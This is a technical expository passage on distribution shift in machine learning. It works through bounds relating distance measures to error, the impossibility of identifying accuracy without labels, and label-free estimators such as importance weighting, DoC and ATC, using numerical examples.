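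change in error = ∫ (q(x) − p(x)) · e_p(x) dx + ∫ q(x) · (e_q(x) − e_p(x)) dx

The first term measures how far the inputs have shifted towards those the model tends to get wrong, and it is negative if they have shifted away from them. The second term measures how much the error rate for given inputs has changed. Under covariate shift the second term is zero, because the model's answers and the label probabilities for each input stay the same. Under concept shift it can be large even when every distance between p(x) and q(x) is zero.

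Label shift usually affects both terms, so it is easier to add up the error by class. Suppose a model misses 30% of patients with pneumonia and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises by 15 points, from 5% to 20%, the error rises from 11% to 14%. The increase is 0.15 · (30% − 10%), or 3 points.

Total variation limits the size of the first term. Some inputs become more common and others less common. The gains add up to the total variation, and so do the losses. The error rises most if all the lost probability comes from inputs where the model errs least and all of it goes to inputs where the model errs most. Therefore

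| ∫ (q(x) − p(x)) · e_p(x) dx | ≤ TV(p, q) · (max e_p − min e_p)

If the model's error rate is the same for all inputs, the bracket on the right is zero, so even a large covariate shift does no harm.

### The same distance, opposite effects

Suppose half the source inputs belong to group A, where 90% of labels are positive, and half to group B, where 30% are. The model predicts "positive" for every input in A and "negative" for every input in B. It is right on 90% of A and 70% of B, so its accuracy is 80%.

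Now let the groups change in size while the labels within each group keep their frequencies. If A shrinks to 20% of the inputs, accuracy falls to

0.2 · 90% + 0.8 · 70% = 74%

If A grows to 80%, accuracy rises to 86%. Total variation is 0.3 in both cases, and the spread of the error rates is 30% − 10% = 20 points, so by the formula above, accuracy can change by at most 0.3 · 20 = 6 points. Both shifts change it by the full 6 points, in opposite directions. The other distances from the previous section don't distinguish the two cases either. The population stability index is 0.42 for both, far above the upper cut-off of 0.25, although in one case the model has become more accurate.

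The loss also depends on the model. A cruder model that predicts "positive" for everyone is right on 90% of A and 30% of B. When A shrinks to 20%, its accuracy falls by 18 points, from 60% to 42%, which is three times the first model's loss under the same shift.

In the blood test example from the previous section, the source results follow N(0,1), and the mean rises as the covariate shift grows. Three models each misdiagnose 10% of source patients. The first errs on results above 1.28, the second on results close to 0, and the third on results below −1.28.

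| Rise in the mean | Total variation | Error, mistakes at the top | Error, mistakes in the middle | Error, mistakes at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 21.7% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 0.383 | 38.9% | 6.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.683 | 76.4% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

A larger shift does more harm with the first model but more good with the other two. The second model is not unusual, since a classifier that separates low results from high ones often makes most of its mistakes near the dividing line, and patients far from the line are easier to classify. The first and third models show the worst and best outcomes these shifts can produce for any model with a source error of 10%. The range of possible errors widens as the distance grows, but the distance alone doesn't determine where in that range a model falls.

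Nguyen and colleagues express this in terms of a mistake region, the set of inputs the model gets wrong. Accuracy changes only if probability moves into or out of that region. They conclude that a monitor that uses only features cannot raise alarms for exactly the harmful shifts. Two of the 14 shifts they tested raised accuracy.

There is still reason to expect larger shifts to do more harm on average. Training fits a model mostly to inputs that are common in the source data. The model tends to do worst on inputs that are rare or absent there, and a large shift is likely to bring more of these inputs. But this is a tendency of trained models, and it has exceptions.

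### A ceiling on the loss

Much of the theory that connects distance to error comes from work on domain adaptation, in which a developer trains a model on one kind of data (the source) for use on another (the target). In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove an upper bound on the target error. The first version of the bound is the source error plus twice the total variation, plus a term for changes in the labels. They consider this version unsatisfactory because nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because total variation takes account of every possible set of inputs, whereas a simple type of model can make mistakes only on sets with a simple shape.

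Their main bound replaces total variation with a distance that depends on the type of model. Let H be a class of models, such as all linear classifiers, and let h be the one in use. Then

error of h on q ≤ error of h on p + ½ d_HΔH(p, q) + λ

Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The middle term, ½ d_HΔH, is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves.

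The proof compares h with this best joint model, h*:

1. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most ½ d_HΔH higher on the target than on the source.
3. On the source, h and h* disagree at most as often as the sum of their two errors.

Adding these up gives the bound.

In the two-group example, H contains four models, since each group can receive either prediction. When A shrinks to 20%, the largest gap in disagreement is 0.3. The best joint model is the one already in use, with an error of 0.20 on the source and 0.26 on the target, so λ is 0.46. The bound is

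0.20 + 0.30 + 0.46 = 0.96

The bound guarantees that the model will be wrong at most 96% of the time, but it is actually wrong 26% of the time. When A grows to 80%, the bound falls to 84% and the true error falls to 14%.

The bound is so loose partly because it has to hold for every model in the class, including those whose mistakes lie where the shift does most damage. It also counts unavoidable errors in λ, even if the source error already includes them. And it can never predict an improvement, because each term it adds to the source error is zero or more.

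Estimating the bound brings further problems. Finding λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues observe that anyone with enough of them would have little need to adapt a source model. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error. Their experiment used Amazon product reviews, with 1,600 words and word pairs as features and up to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With those figures, the sampling term alone comes to about 9, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type.

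Ben-David and colleagues write that their plots of an approximate bound are not "numerical proxies for the true error" and use them to compare trends. They trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones and tested them on clothing reviews. To measure distance, they trained a linear domain classifier on the unlabelled reviews. Training on product types further from clothing led to more errors. One would expect distance to matter here, because many words of praise and complaint are the same for all products. The paper treats λ as negligible for that reason, which leaves distance as the main difference between the sources.

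### Predicting accuracy from distance

To forecast harm from distance, we have to convert the distance into accuracy points. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether a conversion learned on some shifts carries over to others. They used image classifiers of 12 designs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each classifier, they measured the distance between its internal features on original ImageNet images and on artificially corrupted versions, and recorded the loss of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to these pairs and used it to predict accuracy on images that differed from ImageNet for natural reasons, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames.

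Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 points. Predictions from MMD had an error of 10 points. The Fréchet distance did worse, and scores from a domain classifier were hardly better than assuming no change. Taking the model's average confidence as its accuracy gave an error of 9.2 points, without any distance or fitted line. The method Guillory and colleagues propose, which uses the change in average confidence, reduced the error to 5.0 points.

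The paper concludes that common distances fail to give reliable estimates. That is a little too strong for MMD, which removed more than half of the naive error. But its average error of 10 points is still too large for most decisions about a model in use, and using the model's confidence gives about the same result with less work.

The result was quite different when they tested the fitted line on other artificial corruptions. There the Fréchet distance tied for the lowest average error, at 3.9 points, compared with 33 points for assuming no change. This is probably because corruptions such as noise and blur all make images harder to recognise, so difficulty rises with distance. A sketch differs from a photograph in another way, so the accuracy lost per unit of distance may not be the same.

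Ranking shifts by distance can badly misjudge which does more harm. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) examined a model that classifies microscope images of tissue by matching them to short descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. The images came from five hospitals. Three used the same scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each had a scanner of a different make. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals. They divided every distance by the average distance between the reference data and random batches of the same data, so a score of 1 means ordinary sampling variation. They measured performance by the AUC for telling tumour from normal tissue.

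| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| MMD and Wasserstein distance | about 25 | about 25 |
| Mahalanobis distance | about 130 | about 270 |
| Change in AUC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.05 |

The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far examples lie from the average relative to the usual spread, was twice as large for the second hospital, where the model did slightly better than on the reference data. MMD and Wasserstein distance were about the same for both hospitals. Guan and Zhou call input shift an "unsigned" measure because it shows that the images have changed but not whether the model will do better or worse. They still recommend it as an early warning of change. In their data, an alarm based on distance would have gone off at both hospitals, although the shift was harmful at only one.

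The study doesn't show how often this happens. The 20 batches from each hospital all come from the same shift, so there are only two shifts to compare. The scores also depend on batch size, because Guan and Zhou divide by the sampling variation, which is smaller for larger batches. The reference images stood in for data on which a hospital knows the model works. They were separate from the model's training images, because a commercial product's training data are often unavailable. An image can therefore be far from the reference images but close to the training data, which might help explain the improvement at the second hospital.

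### When distance and harm rise together

Distance tracks harm best when researchers vary the strength of a single kind of shift and hold everything else constant. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) reports tests of a traffic-light controller trained by trial and error. In four scenarios taken from real roads, the controller let through a smaller share of the traffic as the KS distance from its training conditions grew. The scenarios also differed in their total number of vehicles, so the researchers could not single out distance as the cause. When they fixed the number of vehicles and changed only how the traffic was distributed, the controller's performance again fell as the distance grew.

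Even where error grows steadily with the size of a shift, the rate can vary between kinds of shift. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a neural network that receives a few worked examples and predicts the value for a new input. A parameter σ set the strength of each shift. At σ = 1, meaning no shift, the normalised error was 0.229. Enlarging the values to be predicted raised the error gradually, to 0.792 at σ = 10. Changing the range of the inputs instead raised it to 0.768 at only σ = 3. Because σ is an experimental setting and not a distance between distributions, equal values need not mean equally large shifts. But a warning level chosen for the first kind of shift would trigger far too late for the second.

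The strongest correlation across different tasks comes from Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *TabMF*. They trained neural networks to turn a whole labelled table into one list of numbers. For nine prediction tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of shifts in tabular data, they computed the distance between the source data's list and the target data's list. They then ranked the tasks by this distance and by published accuracy losses averaged over many types of model. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) was 0.933 for one version of their network and 0.917 for the other.

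Three features of this test limit what a monitoring team can conclude from it. Most importantly, the networks used the labels of the target data as well as the inputs, so the distance can reflect changes in the relation between the two, but a team that has those labels can measure accuracy directly. The losses were also averaged over many models, which smooths out differences in where each model makes mistakes. Finally, the test covered only nine tasks, and Kamel and colleagues decline to treat the order of the methods as evidence that one is better than another.

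The choice of representation also made a large difference. Other ways of summarising the same tables gave correlations of 0.850, 0.733, 0.617, 0.583 and −0.150. The −0.150 came from an older network called the Neural Statistician and shows almost no relation to harm. A distance is more likely to follow accuracy if its representation captures what matters for the prediction, but the user usually needs labelled examples of past shifts to check this.

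*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) found a more modest relationship in a larger set of comparisons, using a distance that leaves out target labels. It studied neural networks that imitate climate simulations and have to work in conditions outside their training data. The study measured covariate shift with the energy distance, which compares pairs of examples within and between samples, much as MMD does. Within groups of 108 to 302 comparisons, it correlated this distance with the growth in the networks' error. Nearly all the correlations were positive and most were statistically significant, so larger shifts tended to do more harm.

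The relation was loose, though. The highest correlation was 0.57, for the northern mid-latitudes, so distance accounted for about a third of the variation in error growth there (0.57 squared). For networks in the group labelled September to November, the correlation was 0.21, or about 4% of the variation, and the rank correlation was not significant. A forecaster could use such a relation to decide which regions to check first, but it would be a poor basis for judging whether the error in one region had passed a limit.

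A team with some labelled data can test whether distance predicts harm for its own model. Following the procedure in *CaliPPer* (2026), which deals with models that predict binding, the team orders the labelled examples by their distance from the training data, divides them into four to eight bins of equal size, and computes the model's performance in each bin. The correlation between distance and performance shows how consistently performance declines, and the slope of a fitted line shows how fast. Two models with similar correlations can have very different slopes.

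With so few bins, the test can detect only a very regular decline. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the correlation must be below −0.95 with four bins and below about −0.71 with eight. The procedure also compares near and far examples within one labelled set. If the far examples in that set are blurred photographs, the slope measures how blur affects the model, and the team would need new labels to learn whether a change of camera has the same effect.

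## Can harm be established without labels?

Whether a shift has lowered a model's accuracy depends on how labels relate to inputs in the target data. Even an unlimited supply of unlabelled examples would reveal only the distribution of the inputs, q(x), and the same inputs can be labelled in many different ways.

A quantity is identifiable if the stated assumptions and an unlimited amount of the kind of data available would leave only one possible value for it. If target accuracy isn't identifiable, neither a larger sample nor a better method can determine it.

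### One set of inputs, many accuracies

In the two-group example from the previous section, 90% of group A and 30% of group B are positive in the source, and the model predicts "positive" for A and "negative" for B. Suppose A's share of the inputs falls from 50% in the source to 20% in the unlabelled target data.

Under covariate shift, accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, as before.

Under label shift, each class keeps its own mix of groups. In the source, 75% of positives and 12.5% of negatives belong to A. If π is the share of positives in the target, then A's share of the target is

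0.75 · π + 0.125 · (1 − π) = 0.20

which gives π = 0.12. The model is right about the positives in A and the negatives in B, so its accuracy is

0.12 · 75% + 0.88 · 87.5% = 86%

Without any assumption, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

| What happened to the labels | Positives in A | Positives in B | Positives overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 90% | 30% | 42% | 74% |
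| Label shift | 45% | 3.75% | 12% | 86% |
| Most favourable case | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Least favourable case | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The unlabelled data are identical in all four rows, with 20% of inputs in A and 80% in B. A user who tolerates a loss of five points would call the change harmful if it is a covariate shift, but the model has improved if it is a label shift.

Outside information can narrow the range. If a hospital knows that 12% of its target patients are positive, but not which ones, the model's accuracy must lie between 68% (if all the positives are in B) and 92% (if all are in A).

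### Why no method can close the gap

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result that makes no assumptions about the classifier. Even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the target distribution of labels given inputs, q(y | x), is identifiable.

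If only one relation is possible, the user can combine it with q(x) to calculate any classifier's accuracy. To prove the converse, suppose that two relations remain possible and that they differ on some inputs that occur in the target. The user could then build a classifier that predicts "negative" wherever the first relation makes positives more likely than the second does, and "positive" wherever it makes them less likely. On all these inputs, the classifier errs more often under the first relation than under the second, so it has two possible accuracies, and the user can't tell from the data which is correct.

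In the two-group example, both groups have more positives under covariate shift than under label shift, so the classifier from the proof predicts "negative" for everyone. Its error is 42% under covariate shift and 12% under label shift.

The theorem covers all classifiers together, but a user usually has one model, whose accuracy may be identifiable even when q(y | x) is not. For example, if a hospital knows that 12% of its patients are positive but not which ones, it still knows that a model predicting "negative" for everyone is right 88% of the time.

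Garg and colleagues overlook a case of this kind in their illustration, where the inputs of each class follow a bell curve and the user knows only that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift. They claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier. But one term in their appendix has the wrong sign, and once corrected it can cancel the other term. For example, if the classes are equally common in the source and their curves have means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a model that divides them at 0 has an error of 15.9% under both assumptions. The paper's wider conclusion that no single method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift still holds. In the two-group example, such a method would have to return both 74% and 86% from the same data.

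Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already proved related limits on learning. They consider an algorithm that must produce a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The bound in the previous section adds the input distance and the joint error λ to the source error. The theorems show that, even under covariate shift, a small value of one of these two added terms isn't enough for the algorithm to succeed if the other is large.

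An example with 2,000 numbered points along a line shows why a small distance is not enough. Source inputs occur only at the odd points, and all of them are negative. Target inputs occur only at the even points, and they are either all negative or all positive. Both cases count as covariate shift, because no input occurs in both source and target. The shares of source and target inputs in any stretch of the line differ by at most a thousandth, so the distance term is tiny for models that divide the line at a single threshold. But the algorithm has no information about which labels the target has. Any classifier's target error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

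In the same construction, accuracy on the target cannot be estimated without labels. A model that predicts "negative" everywhere is 100% accurate on the source and either 100% or 0% accurate on the target. A similar construction, with the target inputs confined to a small part of the line, shows that a small joint error is not enough when the distance is large.

Transforming the inputs until source and target look alike doesn't solve the problem either. A model can still fail on the target when its features match across the two and its source error is low. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which the distribution of inputs within each class changes.

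### The price of preparing for every possibility

A cautious user might try to act in a way that is safe whatever the target's labels are. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (July 2026) worked out a drawback of doing this for prediction sets. A prediction set lists several plausible labels instead of one. They study a class-conditional guarantee, which must hold for each class separately. For example, the set must contain the correct label for at least 90% of the patients with each disease. Always listing every disease would meet this requirement but be useless, so the sets also need to be small.

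The proof uses two target distributions that have the same inputs but different labels. For example, suppose 20% of target patients belong to group A, and another 5% are group B patients with a certain disease. In one distribution nobody in A has the disease, and in the other everybody in A has it.

If everybody in A has the disease, A contains 80% of all cases. To cover 90% of cases, a rule must list the disease for at least 87.5% of the patients in A, even if it covers every case in B. Without target labels, the rule must do the same even if nobody in A has the disease. At least 17.5% of all target patients would then have a disease on their list that nobody in their group has. More unlabelled data would not reduce this percentage.

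### Assumptions that give an answer

Under covariate shift, the user can take the model's error rate for each input from the labelled source data and average it over the target inputs. That calculation gave the 74% above. It also requires overlap, meaning that every input that occurs in the target must occur in the source. If the source covers the target, the target error is identifiable even when the distributions are far apart. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly finds that penalising the distance between densities is often wasteful when training models for a new domain, and proposes a bound based on how well the source covers the target.

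Unlabelled data can show that the overlap assumption is false. Suppose that 20% of target images carry a logo that never occurs in the source, and that covariate shift holds for the rest. If the model is right on 95% of the rest, its overall accuracy is between 76% and 96%, depending on its accuracy on the images with the logo.

Unlabelled data cannot refute the covariate shift assumption that each input's label probabilities have stayed the same. Even target labels may not be enough. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that if there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source and target samples, and without shared inputs, any labels are consistent with covariate shift. Two photographs of skin lesions, for example, almost never match pixel for pixel, so a test of the assumption must also assume that similar photographs have similar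 label probabilities.

Overlap can also be too thin to be useful in practice. If only one in a million source images contains the logo, accuracy is identifiable in principle, but the user would need millions of labelled source examples to test the model on a few images with the logo. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that learning a target model can require ever more data as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, most of that data can be unlabelled target examples.

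Wrongly assuming covariate shift can make an accuracy estimate completely wrong. In an example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are positive except those between 0.7 and 0.9. The best model with a single threshold predicts "positive" below 0.7 and "negative" above it, and is right 90% of the time. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Source inputs in that range are positive, so covariate shift implies a target accuracy of 0%. If the target labels are actually negative, the accuracy is 100%. Retraining on source data reweighted to match the target inputs makes the model predict "positive" above 0.9, which fixes it if covariate shift holds but makes every target prediction wrong if the labels have flipped.

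Label shift makes accuracy identifiable in a different way, because the target inputs are then a mixture of the source classes in new proportions. The user can solve for those proportions, as in the calculation that gave 12% positives. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) requires the training data to contain every class that occurs in the target. The classes must also be distinguishable from their inputs. If two diseases produced identical X-rays, the X-rays could not show how many patients have each. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) states this condition as linear independence, which means that no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

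Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. In the two-group example, 12.5% of negatives and 75% of positives belong to A, so under label shift A's share of the target must lie between those two figures. A share of 80% would rule it out. Any share within the range is consistent with label shift, because two groups give only one number to match and some mix of the classes will match it. Three groups give two numbers, and a single class share has to match both, so data produced by another kind of shift will often be inconsistent with label shift.

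A good fit doesn't establish label shift, though. Whenever the source distribution covers the target inputs, some covariate shift would produce exactly the same input distribution. Unlabelled data can therefore rule out label shift, but they can't provide evidence for it over covariate shift.

Choosing between the two requires knowledge of how the data arise. Lipton, Wang and Smola consider label shift a reasonable assumption in medical diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. Suppose A consists of patients with a cough. If the disease has become rarer, fewer patients cough, and the model's accuracy is 86%. Now suppose A consists of older patients, who are more often ill, and the clinic has begun treating more young people. If the risk at each age is unchanged, the accuracy is 74%.

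Such knowledge may justify an assumption for some features and not for others. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts flu from age, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Clinicians measure the temperature at some sites, and patients report it themselves at others. The sites also differ in their patients' ages. The probability of flu given all three features changes between sites, but the probability given only age and exposure does not. The accuracy of a model that uses only age and exposure is therefore identifiable, provided the source covers the ages and exposures in the target.

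A weaker assumption, that the labels have changed by at most a known amount, gives a range for accuracy instead of a single value. In the two-group example, if the share of positives in each group has moved by at most 10 points since the source data, accuracy is between 64% and 84%. The user would have to know that neither share had moved by more than 4 points to call the shift benign with a tolerance of 10 points, or that each had moved by less than 1 point to call it harmful with a tolerance of 5 points.

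Unlabelled data can't refute a bound of this kind or a bound on the joint error λ, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls "nonestimable".

Unlabelled data can partly test a limit on the density ratio, such as the assumption that no combination of input and label has become more than twice as common. In the example, accuracy would then be between 60% and 90%. The limit also applies to the inputs alone. Group B's share has grown from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, so the unlabelled data rule out a limit of 1.5 but not a limit of 2.

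Sometimes the user doesn't need to choose between assumptions. With a tolerance of ten points, the shift in the example is benign under both covariate shift and label shift. The conclusion still fails if the labels changed in some other way.

### Are real shifts worst cases?

A common-sense objection to the impossibility results is that they allow for shifts that hardly ever happen. In the worst case in the table, every patient in the group that was 90% positive is now negative, and every patient in the other group is positive. The theorems show that such a shift would defeat any label-free method, but they don't show how often one occurs.

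There is some evidence that a model's accuracy after a shift can be estimated without labels. Garg and colleagues proposed a method that estimates it from the model's confidence. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers acknowledge that the method must still fail on some shifts, as their theorem implies.

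Benchmark shifts may be easier to assess without labels than the shifts that occur in use. Researchers often create them by corrupting images or collecting new ones for an existing set of classes, and a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" after someone adds noise to it. These tests contain little concept shift, so good results on them don't show how well a method would work when concept shift occurs.

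Han and colleagues found very different outcomes on real data. They used labelled source examples to set a separate prediction-set threshold for each class, aiming for 90% coverage of every class. When a system that recognises human actions met a new camera view, average coverage in the weakest tenth of its classes was 89.7%, compared with 82.6% for a single shared threshold. When they moved from one action dataset to another recorded with different sensors, overall coverage was only 49.4%, and coverage of the weakest class was almost zero. They report that no one could have predicted which outcome would occur from the source thresholds alone. They also caution that one can't tell from these failures what kind of shift caused them.

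To support the reply, researchers would need a collection of shifts from actual use, chosen without regard to how they turned out, with target labels obtained afterwards. They would need to report each label-free estimate's largest errors as well as its average error, because an average of two points can include an occasional error of 40. They would also need to use the number of shifts, not batches, as the sample size. Even if a method judged all 30 of 30 independent shifts correctly, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

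Such a record helps with a new shift only if it resembles those in the collection. Unlabelled data can't confirm this resemblance, because they can show whether the new shift's inputs are different but not whether its labels behave in the same way.

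## How well can accuracy be estimated from unlabelled data?

A label-free estimate combines labelled source data, unlabelled target data and an assumption about how the two are related. No method works for every shift, so choosing a method mostly means choosing an assumption. Researchers usually score the methods by mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true accuracy across a set of shifts. If the error is 5 points, a model with a true accuracy of 80% typically gets an estimate of about 75% or 85%.

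### Reweighting the source labels

Importance weighting is the standard method under covariate shift. It reuses the labelled source examples but counts each one in proportion to how much more common its input has become:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

In the two-group example, group A shrinks from 50% of the inputs to 20%, and group B grows from 50% to 80%. Each source example in A gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and each one in B gets 1.6. The model is right on 90% of A and 70% of B, so the weighted accuracy is

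0.5 · 0.4 · 90% + 0.5 · 1.6 · 70% = 74%

which is the true figure under covariate shift.

Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because fewer examples carry most of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the number of labels that n weighted labels are worth is

n_eff = n · (mean of w)² / (mean of w²)

In the example, the mean weight is 1 and the mean squared weight is 1.36, so 1,000 labels count as about 735. This number drops quickly as the shift grows. If the mean blood-test result rises by half a standard deviation, 1,000 labels count as 779. They count as 368 if it rises by one standard deviation and 18 if it rises by two. The number also drops as more features shift. If ten independent tests each rise by half a standard deviation, 1,000 labels count as 82, and with twenty such tests they count as 7.

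Inputs that are rare in the source cause the most trouble. Suppose 20% of target images carry a logo that appears on only one source image in a thousand. Each source image with the logo gets a weight of 200, and 1,000 labelled source images give about as much precision as 25 equally weighted ones. There is also a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 images has the logo. The estimate then leaves out a fifth of the target, but the calculation still returns a number. Capping the weights reduces the noise but moves the estimate back towards source accuracy.

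In practice the user doesn't know p and q and has to estimate the weights, often with a domain classifier. If the classifier gives input x a probability h(x) of coming from the target, and there are n_s source and n_t target examples, then

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) · h(x) / (1 − h(x))

When h is close to 1, small errors in h change the weight a lot. With equal numbers of examples, an h of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and an h of 0.995 gives 199.

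Garg and colleagues tested a version that weights examples by the model's confidence alone, to avoid estimating weights over thousands of pixels. It assumes instead that predictions made with a given confidence are right equally often in the source and target data.

### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

Under label shift, the model's own predictions reveal how common each class has become. Lipton, Wang and Smola's method from 2018 uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer to examples of each class:

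1. Measure the confusion matrix on labelled source data.
2. Count how often the model gives each answer on the target.
3. Solve for the class frequencies that would produce those counts.
4. Average the model's accuracy on each class, using the new frequencies.

Take the earlier model that detects 70% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If it flags 22% of target patients, and π is the share with pneumonia, then

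0.70 · π + 0.10 · (1 − π) = 0.22

which gives π = 20%. The estimated accuracy is 0.20 · 70% + 0.80 · 90% = 86%.

The correction works best when the model separates the classes well. With 1,000 target patients, the flagged share has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Dividing that by the 60-point gap between 70% and 10% gives a standard error of about 2 points in π. If the model flagged 70% of pneumonia patients and 60% of the others, the gap would be only 10 points and the standard error in π would be about 15 points.

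The estimate can also be wrong if the shift is of another kind. Suppose pneumonia stays at 5%, but a new X-ray machine raises the model's false alarm rate from 10% to 20%. The model now flags 22.5% of patients. The correction treats the increase as an outbreak and gives an estimated accuracy of 85.8%, but the true accuracy is 79.5%.

### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each class, and the highest is the model's confidence in its answer. If the model is calibrated on the target, its average confidence equals its accuracy. In the two-group example, a model calibrated on the source would be 90% confident on A and 70% confident on B. Its average confidence on the target would be 74%, which matches the estimate from importance weighting. If the shift was a label shift, that estimate is 12 points too low.

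Neural networks are often overconfident, and a model calibrated on the source may not be calibrated on the target. The difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, partly corrects for this. In its simplest form, it estimates target accuracy as the source accuracy minus the fall in average confidence from source to target. The estimate is exact if the model is overconfident by the same amount on both.

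Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, counts the examples above a confidence threshold instead of averaging confidence. The user chooses the threshold t so that the share of source examples with confidence above t equals the source accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target examples with confidence above t.

Suppose a model is right on eight of ten labelled source examples, with these confidences:

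- Source: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.71, 0.69, 0.53
- Target: 0.99, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.82, 0.73, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.51

Eight of the source values lie above 0.70, so that is the threshold. Only six target values do.

| Method | Calculation | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean of the target values | 77% |
| DoC | 80% − (85% − 77%) | 72% |
| ATC | 6 of 10 above 0.70 | 60% |

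ATC doesn't require every answer above the threshold to be right. On the source, the wrong answers above it and the right answers below it are equal in number and cancel out. For any target,

accuracy − ATC estimate = share right and below t − share wrong and above t

so the estimate is exact only if the two shares are equal on the target as well. Confident mistakes make it too optimistic.

Garg and colleagues proved that ATC works in a simple artificial case with two features. One feature determines the label, and the other is only correlated with the label in the source data. The model partly relies on the second feature, so its accuracy drops when that correlation weakens. ATC estimates the drop correctly, even if the correlation reverses. But if the first feature's values also move closer to the boundary between the classes, ATC overestimates accuracy.

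Their experiments compared all the methods on the same models and shifts. They first calibrated each model on source data by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. The table gives each method's mean absolute error in percentage points. The ATC results are for the version that uses the entropy of all the class probabilities instead of the highest probability.

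| Shift | Weighting by confidence | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 10.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| MNIST to other digit collections | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 3.5 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

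Average confidence and difference of confidences (DoC) score almost the same because calibration brings average confidence on the source data close to source accuracy. The DoC estimate is then nearly equal to average confidence on the target data.

In the last two rows, the target contains subgroups that were missing from training, as if a model trained on some dog breeds had to recognise others. ATC still does best, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions. Labelled examples of past shifts help only partly. Garg and colleagues fitted DoC to labelled shifts within the original subgroups of living things, then applied it to new subgroups. This reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which is still higher than the 10.2 points ATC achieved without being fitted to labelled shifts.

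Confidence optimal transport (COT) estimates error as the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities on the target and the class frequencies in the source. This assumes that the class frequencies are the same in the target as in the source, so label shift can make the estimate wrong. A variant, COTT, adds a threshold.

### Agreement between models

Another approach is to train two models on the same source data with different random settings and use the rate at which they disagree on the target data as the estimate of the error rate. This is called generalised disagreement equality.

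Using the disagreement between two models to estimate their error rate works only if they share the right proportion of their mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and each model is wrong on 10% of inputs. The models disagree on 20% of inputs if they share none of their mistakes, and on no inputs if they share all of them. Disagreement equals the error rate only if they share exactly half. In Garg and colleagues' tests, this method had an error of 6.2 points on the natural ImageNet shifts, about the same as the error from using average confidence. But its error was 17.9 points on Amazon reviews and 24.4 on MNIST.

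A more elaborate method uses many models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that, on many shifts, the target accuracy of different models rises with their source accuracy along a nearly straight line, but fitting that line requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when the accuracy of neural networks follows such a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agree tends to follow almost the same one. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so the line can be estimated from unlabelled target data.

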